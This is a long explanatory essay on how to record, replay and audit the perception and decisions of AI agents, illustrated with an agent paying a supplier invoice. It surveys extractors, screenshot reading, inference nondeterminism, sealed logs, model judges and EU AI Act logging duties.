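Plain text avoids the problems of resizing. A tokeniser, which is fixed code, splits an email into tokens, and every character reaches the model. Anthropic says its API accepts 200,000 tokens or more (about 500 pages), and a million with some models, so a developer can often send a whole file instead of writing an extractor for it.

The model then has to find and interpret the relevant passages, which it does in the same pass. Suppose the supplier sends a 60-page email thread, and a message on page 40 corrects the total from 1.250,00 to 1.150,00, but the agent still pays 1,250 euros. The stored input shows that the model received the correction, but not whether it missed the message or matched it to another invoice.

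An extractor might make the same mistake, for example by reading only the first message, but a reviewer could compare its output with the captured thread and list everything it had left out. A model's reply doesn't show which passages the model ignored. The reviewer can ask, but the answer would be another description by the model and could omit the same message again.

A better test is to remove the message and run the model again. *Mirage Probes* (2026) does this with images, comparing a model's answers with and without the picture, because an answer given with the picture can't show on its own whether the model used it. If the agent pays 1,250 euros with or without the correction, the correction probably had no effect on the amount. The reviewer needs several runs of each version, since a model can give different answers to the same input. The reviewer also needs a suspect passage to test,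 so this method can't produce a complete list of what the model overlooked in 60 pages.

### Numbered marks and screen parsers

Developers can recover part of the missing record with Set-of-Mark prompting, in which software draws numbered labels on the controls in a screenshot before the model sees it. The model chooses a number, and the harness clicks the corresponding control. Because the model no longer has to estimate coordinates, it is less likely to narrowly miss the intended button. If the Pay button is number 21 and the model replies "Click [21]", a reviewer with the marked image knows which control the model selected, but not how it read the amount due.

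If the labels come from the DOM, ordinary code determines where they go. Where no usable structure exists, a learned screen parser can propose them. This model is trained to turn a screenshot into a list of elements, with a type, a position and any text for each. For the invoice, the list might include the text "1.250,00" in a box from (1500, 705) to (1556, 715) and a button labelled "Pay" further down. When accessibility data is poor, the tool layer that Liu and colleagues built similarly runs character recognition on the screen and gives the agent each line of text with its position and a label for its source. It also saves the full set of candidates, so a developer can later check whether the right target was absent, filtered out or ranked too low.

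Such a list is much easier to audit than a click alone. If the parser returns "1.260,00", the reviewer can see the error by comparing the list with the screenshot, and knows that it arose before the agent decided anything. But the parser is still a trained network that may skip a control or misread a digit, and its code contains no rule that would explain the mistake or predict which other invoices it affects. Freezing the parser's version makes its output easier to repeat but no more accurate.

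The list may also not include everything the agent used. Many agents receive the screenshot too, and Han and colleagues note that models rely on it to tell similar elements apart on visually rich pages. An agent could receive a list with the correct total and still take a different number from the screenshot.

### What pixels add

Developers accept these difficulties because a picture contains information that trees often lack, such as layout and emphasis. On an invoice with two columns of figures, alignment may be the only sign of which amounts are net and which include tax. If the supplier's styling strikes through an old total and prints the new one in bold, an extractor that collects only text will return two amounts with nothing to distinguish them. A chart published as an image may have no figures in the tree. Liu and colleagues list further cases in which an agent may need character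 recognition or vision, including custom canvases, remote desktops, media timelines and image-only buttons.

A model can misread the pixels it receives. OpenAI warns that its models may struggle with charts that use colour or line style to convey meaning, and with tasks that need precise positions. Anthropic says Claude's object counts can be approximate. A screenshot also normally shows only the visible part of a page, so an agent must scroll down to see the total at the bottom of a long invoice.

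Current agents seem to do worse when they cannot see the whole screen. In *A11y-CUA Dataset* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Natalie and colleagues, 2026), an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 78 per cent of 60 everyday computer tasks under normal conditions, but only 28 per cent when it had to use a screen magnifier set to 150 per cent, as some people with low vision do.

A screenshot also shows roughly what a person would have seen, without the transparent and off-screen text that an accessibility tree can contain. An attacker can still put instructions or manipulated images in the visible part of the page. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues point out that sighted people can follow an agent that works from screenshots and take over when it goes wrong. Blind and low-vision users get little accessible feedback from such agents and can't easily supervise them, so a record made only of screenshots would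 exclude them from checking the payment.

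## Whether the same input gives the same reading twice

Suppose the company runs its agent twice on invoice 2041, and the agent enters 1250.00 in the payment form the first time and 1.25 the second. The supplier, or an attacker, may have changed the page between the runs. The harness may have captured an unchanged page differently, for example before a script had filled in the total. Or the model may have received identical observations both times and produced different answers.

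The two payments alone don't let a reviewer tell these cases apart. With both captures as well, the reviewer can compare them, rerun the extractor on each, and send the same observation to the model several more times. Repeating the model test is useful because the replies can still differ after developers switch off the random element.

### Why temperature zero does not guarantee identical output

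At each step of its reply, a language model computes a score for every token it could write next. Software then picks one, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the software always picks the token with the highest score, so the same input should produce the same text. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, reports that the output of hosted models varies even at this setting and traces the cause.

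The explanation starts with rounding. Computers store the numbers in a neural network in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. A computer that kept only three digits would round 1,004 to 1,000, so adding 4 to 1,000 twice would still give 1,000. Adding the two 4s first would give 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. The total therefore depends on the order of addition. In a demonstration with real floating-point numbers, the lab took eight values that add up to exactly zero, summed them in 10,000 shuffled orders, and got 102 different totals.

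A model's token scores come from many sums of this kind. The lab found that parallel hardware is not the main cause of the variation when a model generates text. Engineers had often blamed it, reasoning that the cores of a graphics processor (GPU) finish, and therefore add, in an unpredictable order. But a GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication a thousand times gets exactly the same result every time.

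A server processes several customers' requests together in a batch to use its hardware efficiently, and the size of the batch can change the order in which numbers are added. The batch size depends on how busy the server is. When the batch is large, each core can compute whole sums by itself, but when it is small, some cores would be idle, so the software may split each sum among several cores and then combine the parts. This changes the order of the additions and therefore the rounding. The server would give the same results if it received the same set of requests again, but a customer controls only their own request and can't see the others.

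These differences are tiny, but they matter when two candidate tokens have almost equal scores. A small change can then put the other token ahead, and everything the model writes afterwards follows from that token. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the lab ran one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero on Qwen-3-235B, a large open model, it got 80 different outputs. The outputs agreed for the first 102 tokens, according to a personal blog post, *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable*. If an invoice agent behaves similarly, it should read a sharp "1.250,00" the same way nearly every time. But if the comma is blurred and two readings have almost equal scores, server traffic could change which amount the agent reads.

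To fix this, the lab rewrote three operations (normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention) so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 outputs then matched, according to a summary on OpenAI's developer forum with the same title as the lab's post, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. This reduces speed, because the software normally handles small batches quickly by splitting sums among idle cores, and a fixed order prevents it from switching to that method only when it helps. For normalisation, the lab expected a single strategy for all batch sizes to give decent performance, but not the best possible.

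### Deterministic serving since 2025

LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a deterministic mode, based on the lab's rewritten operations, for SGLang, an open-source program for serving models. *LLM-42* (2026) instead leaves the fast operations in place. The server generates tokens in the usual way, and the same model then replays them in windows of fixed size, which keeps the order of addition the same. The server checks the original tokens against the replayed ones before releasing any to the user.

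Exact repetition is possible under controlled conditions. *EigenAI* (2026) tested a deterministic system on two separate machines with Nvidia H100 GPUs, using 1,000 prompts that covered summarisation, reasoning and code. It hashed the prompt, token scores and output of each run, and all the hashes matched across 10,000 runs. Scores from the H100 and the older A100 differed by around 10⁻⁷ because the two designs round differently. A reviewer who wants an exact match therefore needs the same type of GPU as well as the same model and software.

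A log entry that gives the exact model version is useful, but it doesn't by itself guarantee that a second run will produce the same reading. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) registered the same model configuration ten times and got matching fingerprints of its weights each time. Each time, it also ran one input on a GPU and repeated it twice. Of the 20 repeats, 16 matched the first output token for token and four did not.

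A company that runs an open model on its own hardware can choose a deterministic mode, but a customer of a hosted service depends on what the provider offers. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, compared repeated outputs from nine models at seven providers, character by character. Scores ranged from 0.987 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.169 for Kimi K2.5, where 1 would mean identical text. A low score may only mean that the model phrased the same answer differently, since prose varied more than code in these tests. Even so, a reviewer could not expect to reproduce such a model's written account of an invoice word for word. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, October 2026) still describes batching and numerical effects as reasons why conventional serving can give different results under supposedly deterministic settings.

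### What a 98 per cent match means

Karvonen and colleagues also reported a result that seems to contradict all this: with fixed settings, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly between the original run and a later check. Zhou cites this figure as evidence that language models are nearly deterministic. The figure is sound, but it describes single tokens, not whole outputs.

The verifier is designed to detect whether a provider really ran the model it advertised. It has a trusted copy of that model, the recorded input and output, and the seed, a number that fixes the sequence of random values used to choose tokens. At each position, it computes which token the trusted copy would choose next, given the recorded text up to that point. If that token differs from the recorded one at position 40, the verifier notes a mismatch, then uses the recorded token 40 when it checks token 41. In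 an ordinary rerun, the model would continue from its own token 40, and the rest of the text might be different.

Small differences per token can add up over a whole reply. If each token had an independent 98 per cent chance of matching, a 100-token reply would match in full only about 13 per cent of the time (0.98¹⁰⁰). Real mismatches are not independent, because they occur mostly where the model is uncertain, so this calculation only illustrates the gap between per-token and whole-reply match rates.

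The match rate also varied between test setups, from 95 per cent to nearly 100 per cent. It was still between 76 and 85 per cent when the verifier deliberately used the wrong seed. Most tokens in a sentence leave little room for choice, which partly explains the high match rates.

The method works well for its intended purpose. After checking only 300 tokens, it could reliably detect that a provider had compressed a model's weights to four bits. An auditor with access to the weights could use it to confirm that the declared model probably produced the logged reply about the invoice. The method would confirm this just as readily if the reply gave the wrong total, such as 1.25.

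### Captures that differ from the start

The experiments so far gave the model a fixed input. An agent has to collect its input from a running computer, and two captures of the same screen are rarely identical.

In *GUI-HARVEST*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) ran agents on 361 tasks from an updated version of the desktop test OSWorld, resetting the computer to a clean snapshot before each run. Screenshots taken after resets one minute apart differed. The causes included the clock, notifications, changing web content and font smoothing. During a run, a slow page or an unexpected dialog could change the effect of an identical click. In one example, two runs took the same first four steps, diverged at the fifth and ended with opposite scores.

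The researchers ran every task three times with each of six models and counted how often the results included both a zero and a positive score. This happened on 11.8 to 20.4 per cent of tasks, depending on the model. The rate was 12.7 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 12.4 per cent for GPT-5, so the inconsistency was not confined to small models. If the researchers had run each task only once, they would have classed many of these tasks simply as ones the agent could or couldn't do.

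These rates combine every source of variation, including any differences in the screen and any differences in the scores the model computed from the same screen. The study shows that identical starting snapshots don't guarantee identical outcomes, but it doesn't show how much of the difference came from the captures.

Lim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *AndroidFlux*, controlled the conditions for phone agents more tightly. They ran each configuration four times, keeping the software image, simulated phone snapshot, app versions, task list and seeds fixed. For three of the six models, the table shows how many of the 116 tasks each model completed in each run.

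| Model | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Owl-1.5-4B | 74 | 74 | 74 | 74 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 77 | 74 | 76 | 79 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 66 | 61 | 60 | 63 |

Equal totals are limited evidence of repeatability, because an agent could complete 74 tasks in each of two runs without completing the same 74. Lim and colleagues give several reasons for the remaining variation. The simulated phone draws its screen independently of the agent, so a screenshot may show an animation halfway through. Caches and permission dialogs left over from earlier tasks change what appears next. Some of the scoring programs depend on the clock. Batching on the model's server also causes differences.

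Repeating the recorded actions doesn't always bring back the recorded state either. The researchers selected 80 points where an agent had made its first mistake and tried to return to each by repeating the same actions. This worked for 65. A main reason for the 15 failures was that some menus list recently used apps first, so their order depended on which tasks had run before. An investigator who replays "tap the third icon" may therefore open a different app than the agent did.

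The researchers rebuilt the original state for each of those 15 cases by hand and saved it as a snapshot. Results still varied between runs that started from the same snapshots. One model, GUI-Owl-7B, recovered from the mistake and finished the task in 6, 5, 8 and 3 of the 15 cases over four runs.

### Live reruns and frozen replays

A reviewer can repeat a run as a live rerun, in which the agent opens the supplier's portal again and reads whatever is there now, or as a frozen replay, in which the harness supplies stored pages and tool responses. Khatchadourian (2026), in the IBM study *Replayable Financial Agents*, points out that the two methods are useful for answering different questions. If the agent pays a different amount in a live rerun, the cause may be the page or the agent, whereas a frozen replay rules out the page.

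A frozen replay needs more than a list of stored responses. If the original agent opened the invoice and then the purchase order, but the replayed agent asks for the supplier's bank details, the harness has no stored answer. Someone has to decide in advance whether it should stop, return an error or use a simulated portal. If a tool changes something, such as marking an invoice as paid, the harness also has to undo the change before the next attempt.

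Reviewers can also repeat only part of the chain, which narrows down the source of a difference:

| Test | What stays fixed | What can still vary |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the extractor on the stored capture | Capture, code version, configuration | Nothing, if the extractor is deterministic |
| Send the stored observation to the model again | The model's input and settings | The model's computation and any random choice of tokens |
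| Frozen replay of the whole run | Stored pages and tool responses | The model's replies, and therefore which pages and tools it requests |
| Live rerun | The task and settings | The page, the capture and the model's replies |

The second and third tests call the model again. Replaying stored model responses, as in the event-log design *The Log is the Agent*, reconstructs what happened but does not show whether the model would give the same responses again.

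### Choosing what has to match

Two runs can agree in one respect and differ in another, so a claim that an agent "behaved the same way" means little unless the reviewer says what was compared. Khatchadourian sets out five levels of comparison, which would apply to the invoice agent as follows.

| Level | What the reviewer compares | A difference it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | The final label | One run pays the invoice and another refers it to a manager |
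| Tool-name set | Which tools appear | Only one run looks up the purchase order |
| Tool-name sequence | Names, order and repetitions | One run opens the invoice twice |
| Names and arguments | Calls and their inputs | One run opens invoice 2014 instead of 2041 |
| Names, arguments and results | Calls, inputs and returned values | The same request returns a corrected total |

Among the four levels that concern tools, a match at a more detailed level guarantees a match at the simpler ones. For example, two runs with the same sequence of tool names must have used the same set of tools. Matching tool use does not guarantee the same decision, because an agent can call the same tools in the same order and still reach a different conclusion.

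The study measures agreement by unanimity. For a case *q* that the agent has handled *k* times,

*U*(*q*) = 1 if φ(*R*₁) = φ(*R*₂) = … = φ(*R*ₖ), and 0 otherwise.

*R*₁ to *R*ₖ are the records of the runs, and φ selects the part to compare, such as the sequence of tool names. For decisions, the final labels replace φ(*R*). The overall score is the average of *U*(*q*) over all cases. A score of 84 per cent therefore means that all runs agreed on 84 per cent of the cases, not that 84 per cent of runs matched some reference run. If only two of three runs agree on a case, unanimity for that case is zero.

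Unanimous agreement also becomes less likely as the number of runs rises. Suppose an agent pays an invoice with probability 0.9 and refers it to a manager with probability 0.1, independently each time. The chance that *k* runs all agree is 0.9ᵏ + 0.1ᵏ, which is 73 per cent for three runs and about 43 per cent for eight. A vendor that reports agreement over three runs will therefore look better than one that reports it over eight, even if their agents are equally variable.

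Khatchadourian applied these measures to 2,957 recorded runs of agents on two sets of invented financial tasks. In one set, the agent investigated a fault in a data record, then chose to fix it, pass it to a person or quarantine it. The last three columns give unanimity as a percentage.

| Model | Cases | Runs per case | Decision | Tool-name set | Tool-name sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 50 | 8 | 94 | 94 | 94 |
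| GPT-OSS 20B | 50 | 8 | 84 | 80 | 74 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50 | 3 | 94 | 76 | 70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 3 | 84 | 56 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 25 | 3 | 64 | 36 | 20 |

Claude Sonnet 4 repeated its decision on 84 per cent of cases but its sequence of tools on only 26 per cent. Some of these differences may be harmless, such as two independent lookups in the opposite order, but others could matter. In one case, where a trade had a negative price, all three runs ended with the decision to quarantine the record, but only the first also called the tool that passes a case to a person. A reviewer who compared only decisions would have missed this difference.

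Conversely, in three cases from the other set of tasks, which concerned suspicious transactions, GPT-OSS 20B used the same sequence of tools every time but reached different decisions across runs.

Perfect agreement can be uninformative too, because an agent can give the same wrong answer every time. Granite 3.3, a text-only model, scored 100 per cent agreement for its tool use on the suspicious transactions because it never called a tool.

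The models in this study are old. The two Claude versions date from May 2025, and Anthropic has released several generations since, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents. The rows are also hard to compare because the models on local hardware ran eight times at temperature zero with a fixed seed, while the hosted ones ran three times, and the Claude models used Anthropic's default temperature.

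The study's logs recorded the temperature as zero, but the program had left that setting out of its requests, so they ran at the default temperature. When the program couldn't find a valid decision in a model's reply, it filled in a standard one, which for the data faults was "quarantine". The logs don't distinguish these from decisions the model made, so some of the agreement may have come from the program. Both problems would mislead someone reviewing a real payment, and more repetitions would not expose either.

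### What an extractor keeps constant

With the same version and settings, a deterministic extractor always turns a stored capture *x* into the same *E*(*x*), however busy the server is. This removes one source of doubt from all these comparisons. If two runs start from the same capture but produce different payments, the reviewer can rule out the observation and look for the cause in the model or in later steps. This holds only if nobody altered the capture in the meantime, which is a reason to keep sealed records.

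An extractor can also ignore some harmless differences between captures. Two screenshots of the portal taken a minute apart may differ because of a clock or a cursor, but an extractor that returns only the invoice number and total gives the same result for both. It can also miss a difference that matters, such as a new notice that the supplier has withdrawn the invoice.

The guarantee covers only reruns on the same saved capture. If the harness captures the page before the total has loaded, the extractor will report a missing total on every rerun, even though a capture one second later would have produced the right amount. If the supplier corrects the invoice, the next live run will start from a different *x* and may correctly give a different result.

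A deterministic extractor returns the same figure each time it reads the same invoice, but the model may still make a different decision about what to do with that figure. An agent that receives 1250.00 twice may pay the invoice the first time and ask for a manager's approval the second.

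## What the audit trail records and what a reviewer can check

Reviewers can rerun an extractor or replay a model call only if the harness saved the necessary material during the original run. By the time anyone complains about a payment, the supplier may have changed the invoice page, and the company can't capture the old version. The material the harness needs to save depends partly on how the agent read the page.

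### What the harness has to keep

| | Deterministic extractor | Model perception |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The capture, with everything the code used, such as the page's styling | The exact image or text that the harness sent, after any resizing or shortening |
| Version | The versions of the extractor and the browser | The model identifier |
| Settings | Length limit, number format, window size | Temperature, image detail and other options in the request |
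| Output | All extracted fields, and the filtered view that reached the model | The model's complete reply, including its tool requests |
| Link to the page | The source location of each field, such as a table cell | Usually none |

An agent that uses an extractor still has a model making decisions, so its harness has to keep records for both. It has to keep the extractor's full output as well as the filtered view, because a filter may have removed a total that the extractor found correctly. It also has to record each value's source location, such as a node in the page's tree, a position in a PDF or a range of characters in an email. Without the location, a reviewer who finds 1250.00 in the output may not know which of several matching figures on the page it came from.

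Khatchadourian recommends giving each run its own identifier, linking each request to its response, and keeping retries separate from the attempts they follow. If the payment form times out and the harness submits it again, a log containing only the successful second attempt won't show a reviewer that the first may have gone through too. The log should also distinguish a tool that returned nothing from one whose response the recorder failed to save.

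TRACE, the auditing framework Hagar built, keeps an unusually complete record. It saves the full context before each model call, the request exactly as sent to the provider, every tool definition and tool call, every change to the agent's working files, and each step by which a stored memory about the user enters the context. It also records both the model name the researcher requested and the one the provider reported, because a provider can change the model behind a name.

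Hagar's experiment with TRACE shows why a record of the page alone is not enough. Six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, answered questions about the 2026 US midterm elections. For each question, their search tool returned the same ten articles. When the context included one sentence saying that the user liked a particular publisher, that publisher appeared among the first three cited sources 33 to 39 percentage points more often. A reviewer with only the search results could not have explained the change. Similarly, a remembered note that a supplier's prices exclude tax could change what an invoice agent pays without appearing in the record of the page.

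TRACE can log all this because the researcher controls the harness. It does not reproduce commercial products such as Codex and Claude Code, which have their own harnesses. Its record of the input also ends with the request sent to the provider, so it can't cover what the provider does afterwards, such as shrinking an image.

### One wrong payment, reviewed twice

Suppose invoice 2041 lists a net amount of 1.050,42 euros, 19 per cent tax and a total of 1.250,00. A side panel shows the value of the original order, which is also 1.050,42. The agent pays 1,050.42 euros, and the supplier complains.

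If the agent used an extractor, the reviewer runs the same version of the code on the stored capture and confirms that it produces the stored output. Because each field has a source location, the reviewer can trace the extracted total to one node on the page. This narrows down the fault:

- If the extractor returned 1050.42 as the total, the source location leads to the wrong cell. The reviewer can find the rule that selected it and run that rule on other stored invoices to look for the same mistake.
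- If the extractor returned 1250.00 but the filtered view has no total, the filter removed it.
- If the filtered view contains the correct total, the error arose in the model's decision or in a later step. The logged tool request shows which amount the model asked the harness to type.

In the last case, the reviewer still won't know why the model chose the net amount.

If the agent used a screenshot, the reviewer can open the stored image and read every figure in it. The tool request contains 1050.42, which appears on the screen twice. The model may have taken it from the invoice or from the side panel, or it may have read the total correctly and deducted the tax. These explanations call for different repairs, but the log would look the same in each case. Rerunning the model with one of the figures covered would show how it tends to behave, but not what it read during the original run. The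 reviewer can prove from the record that the payment was wrong and that the correct total was legible.

*BTS-AgentBench* (Kim and Lee, 2026) measured how much linked records add to a check of the final answer. It turned sensor logs from buildings into tasks in which an agent must find the right sensor, ask for missing details, read values and respond when the user changes the request. Each correct answer links back to the raw data. For example, an air-pressure value of 12.9457 links to a particular file and a reading taken at 07:03:23.640 on 3 February 2022.

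Of 216 failed runs, 123 had passed the final-answer check. In 202 of the 216, the linked records showed failures that this check had missed, including wrong tool arguments, the wrong sensor and forgotten changes to the request. These numbers depend on the benchmark's strict rule that a run fails if it misses any mandatory step, and some missed steps may be harmless in practice. The records also identify the sensor that an agent cited, but not always the tool call that supplied the figure.

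### How much of an answer the evidence supports

After the payment, the agent might report that it paid invoice 2041, that the total was 1,250.00 euros, that payment was due on 14 May and that a manager approved it. Evidence support is the share of such checkable claims that the retained evidence supports. In a slightly simplified form of Khatchadourian's definition:

*F* = (number of claims *c* in *C* for which *g*(*c*, *R*) = supported) / (number of claims in *C*)

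*C* is the set of checkable claims, *R* is the retained evidence, and *g* is the rule or program that grades each claim. If the record supports three of four claims, all except the manager's approval, *F* is 75 per cent.

Khatchadourian calls the formula "a target, not a validated grader", because the difficulty is all in *g*. Suppose the agent claims that an invoice for 1,250 euros was below the company's approval limit of 1,000 euros. The record contains both figures, so a grader that only looks for matching figures would accept the claim, although it is false. The same grader might reject a true claim because its wording differs from the invoice's. Its developer also has to decide how much rounding to allow, how to treat claims that need several pieces of evidence, and what to do with claims that nobody can resolve. If the harness has lost the evidence, the grader should report the loss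 instead of a perfect score.

A company therefore needs to test the grader before relying on it. People who know the task can label a sample of claims, and the company can count how many unsupported claims the grader accepts and how many supported ones it rejects. Khatchadourian could not apply the measure to his own experiments because his program had replaced the tools' outputs in the logs with empty lists where decisions had changed between runs.

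Claims can score high and still be false. If a faulty rule converted "1.250,00" to 1.25 and the harness kept only the converted field, the claim that the total was 1.25 euros would count as supported. The capture would expose the mistake, so it belongs in the evidence. If the capture is a screenshot, though, the grader has to read an image and will usually be another vision-language model.

### Models that judge screenshots

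*CUAAudit* (Sumyk and Kosovan, 2026) tested how well such models can judge an agent's work. Each of five models received a task description and a screenshot of the final screen, then judged whether the agent had completed the task and gave its confidence. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that matched the official results of three desktop benchmarks.

| Judge | macOSWorld | Windows Agent Arena | OSWorld |
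|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91 | 71 | 77 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89 | 75 | 79 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 87 | 68 | 73 |
| InternVL-2-8B | 85 | 69 | 72 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 82 | 66 | 68 |

Accuracy can flatter a judge. If agents fail 70 per cent of the tasks in a benchmark, a judge that always answers "not done" will be right 70 per cent of the time. For agreement between judges, the researchers used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

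κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Kappa measures how much two judges agree beyond chance. It equals (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which they agree and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. If two judges agree on 85 per cent of cases and chance would produce 50 per cent, kappa is 0.7. Kappa between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 0.76 on macOSWorld, 0.66 on Windows Agent Arena and 0.71 on OSWorld. The lowest kappa for any pair was 0.54. The two commercial models' stated confidence matched the results more closely than the three open models' did.

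All five judges are old models, so these figures are weak evidence about current ones. A better model still couldn't see information missing from the final screenshot. A page that displays "Payment submitted" may not show the amount or the receiving account, and it can't show whether a manager approved the payment beforehand.

Newer judges can examine the whole run. *AgentHorizon* (2026), a benchmark with 523 successful and 850 unsuccessful runs, distinguishes judges that receive the history in a single request from judges that use tools to look up observations. A judge that uses tools can leave a useful list of the observations it consulted.

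Reviewers don't always agree, even when they have more evidence. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model labelled 150 runs, using the same written rules and the same record of reasoning, actions and screenshots. They judged whether each benchmark verdict was right and, if a run had failed, whether the agent, the scoring program or the task was at fault. They disagreed on the verdict or on what was at fault in 74 cases, and the researchers sent all 74 to human reviewers. The study also treats benchmark verdicts as fallible, which is another reason to be cautious about accuracy figures that rely on them.

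A model judge can be very accurate on tasks its developers have tested it on. In *CUA-Universe* (2026), three people rescored 960 runs without knowing the judge's scores. Of the 480 runs the judge had accepted, they rated 475 as complete successes and five as partial successes. Of the 480 it had rejected, they rated 25 as complete successes. After adjustment for the usual mix of accepted and rejected runs, the judge and the people agreed on 97 per cent of runs, with a kappa of 0.94.

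That test concerned outcomes, and *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) found that model judges consistently agreed with people less about an agent's process than about its outcome. Process matters to the company with the approval rule, because a payment of the right amount may still have skipped the manager's approval. A model's verdict also relies on model perception, so the company has to keep the judge's input, version and reply too. Even with those records, a reviewer can't trace the verdict to a particular part of the screenshot.

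### What hashes, signatures and timestamps prove

These checks assume that nobody has altered the record. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes an open-source recorder that addresses this. It saves each run as a folder of files and lists a hash of every evidence file in a manifest. If the company turns on sealing, the software signs the manifest, adds an entry to an append-only log, and can obtain a timestamp from an outside service.

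| Mechanism | What it can prove | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The invoice capture matches the one the recorder hashed | Whether someone replaced both the capture and the hash |
| Signature | The holder of a particular key signed the manifest | Who holds the key |
| Timestamp | The signed record existed by a certain time | Whether the timestamp service is trustworthy, and when the harness captured the page |
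| Log entry | The record belongs to a consistent sequence of records | Whether anyone outside the company ever saw that sequence |

Seyedkazemi Ardebili distinguishes an intact record from a trusted one. Anyone can create a key and claim a name for it, so the verifier reports how firmly the signer's identity is established. Anyone can also set up a timestamp service and sign whatever time they choose, so the verifier labels the time "unanchored" unless the reviewer supplies a trusted certificate. In strict mode, it fails records that depend on unconfirmed claims of identity or time.

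None of these mechanisms tests whether the content is right. If the extractor read the total as 1.25, the seal protects the figure 1.25. NovaFabric versions before 0.105 could count the same model call twice, and any doubled counts remain in the records those versions sealed, so a reviewer has to recount the calls from the underlying list.

A seal also can't protect a record until the recorder applies it. The agent's program can write to the folder during the run, so NovaFabric treats the contents as untrusted when the run ends. If it finds planted links or special files, it removes them and marks the record as tampered with. If part of the recorder breaks, the agent keeps running by default and the software notes the gap. The company could therefore have a validly sealed record that lacks the invoice.

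NovaFabric can rerun an agent with stored model and tool responses. By default, the replay stops with an error if the agent requests something that isn't in the record or leaves a stored response unused. This prevents a reviewer from mistaking a different run for a faithful repetition.

### Objections to detailed records

A screenshot is often the better record for a quick check of what happened, because people can usually take in a screenshot of an invoice within seconds, while an accessibility tree may run to hundreds of lines. The human reviewers in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* worked through a screen-by-screen replay. The harness should therefore store screenshots even when an agent reads through an extractor, but label them as material for reviewers. If the model received only the tree, the screenshot doesn't show the model's input, and it will omit any hidden text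 that the tree contained.

Privacy is a more serious objection. A full capture of the supplier's portal may include bank details, employees' names and unrelated invoices, and a desktop screenshot may also show a private message. NovaFabric's replay function depends on stored full prompts and responses. Its design rules make storing them optional, but Seyedkazemi Ardebili reports that the software currently stores them at every recording level, including the one called "minimal".

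The software removes recognised secrets before it seals a record, but its scanner misses passwords, several kinds of access token and personal data in general. An additional tool can mask personal data. Redaction can make auditing harder, because an extractor may give a different result on the redacted page than it did during the run.

Deleting data from a sealed record is also difficult. NovaFabric can encrypt a person's details under a separate key and later destroy the key, which makes the details unreadable without changing the sealed files. This works only if the company chose that option when it recorded the run, and it doesn't cover images, so a clerk's name in a screenshot would remain readable. A single active legal hold (an order to preserve evidence) also postpones every erasure.

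An extractor gives the company more choice about what to keep. The company could delete the full capture once the period for complaints has passed and keep only the invoice number, total and due date. After that, nobody could rerun the extraction or check whether the extractor had picked the wrong cell.

### What EU law requires

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic logging throughout their lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the logs must cover events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after release, and monitor its operation by the organisations that use it. The level of traceability must suit the system's purpose.

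The article specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces against a database. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The article doesn't mention screenshots, page captures or the ability to rerun an extraction.

These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published in July 2026, postponed them. Article 12 now applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in the regulated products that Annex I covers. Systems already in use before the relevant date generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Such systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their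 design does not change.

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives missing technical standards as one reason for the delay. By that update, one standard for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management, and the others were still in development. Companies therefore have little official detail on what an adequate log contains. An agent that only pays supplier invoices would probably fall outside the high-risk categories.

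*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions will not satisfy Article 12 where people and high-risk AI systems work together. This interpretation is not official. The paper says such logs can miss failures in delegation and human oversight. In the invoice example, a log might show that a manager clicked "Approve" but not whether the manager had looked at the total.

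## Which reading errors show themselves and which stay hidden

Companies don't review most payments. They open a run's record when a check fails or a supplier complains, so a reading error that causes neither can continue for months. A silent error is a wrong or missing reading that raises no exception, warning or failed check. The number of silent errors depends on how accurately the agent reads and how many of its mistakes something else catches.

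### Measuring what gets through

The undetected error rate is

*u* = *e*(1 − *d*)

where *e* is the share of readings that are wrong and *d* is the share of those errors that a check catches before the agent acts. Suppose, with invented figures, that an extractor gets the total wrong on 4 per cent of invoices and checks catch 75 per cent of these errors. A model that reads screenshots gets only 2 per cent wrong, but checks catch just 10 per cent of its errors. For 10,000 invoices, this gives:

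| | Extractor | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong readings | 400 | 200 |
| Caught before payment | 300 | 20 |
| Undetected | 100 | 180 |
| Undetected error rate | 1% | 1.8% |

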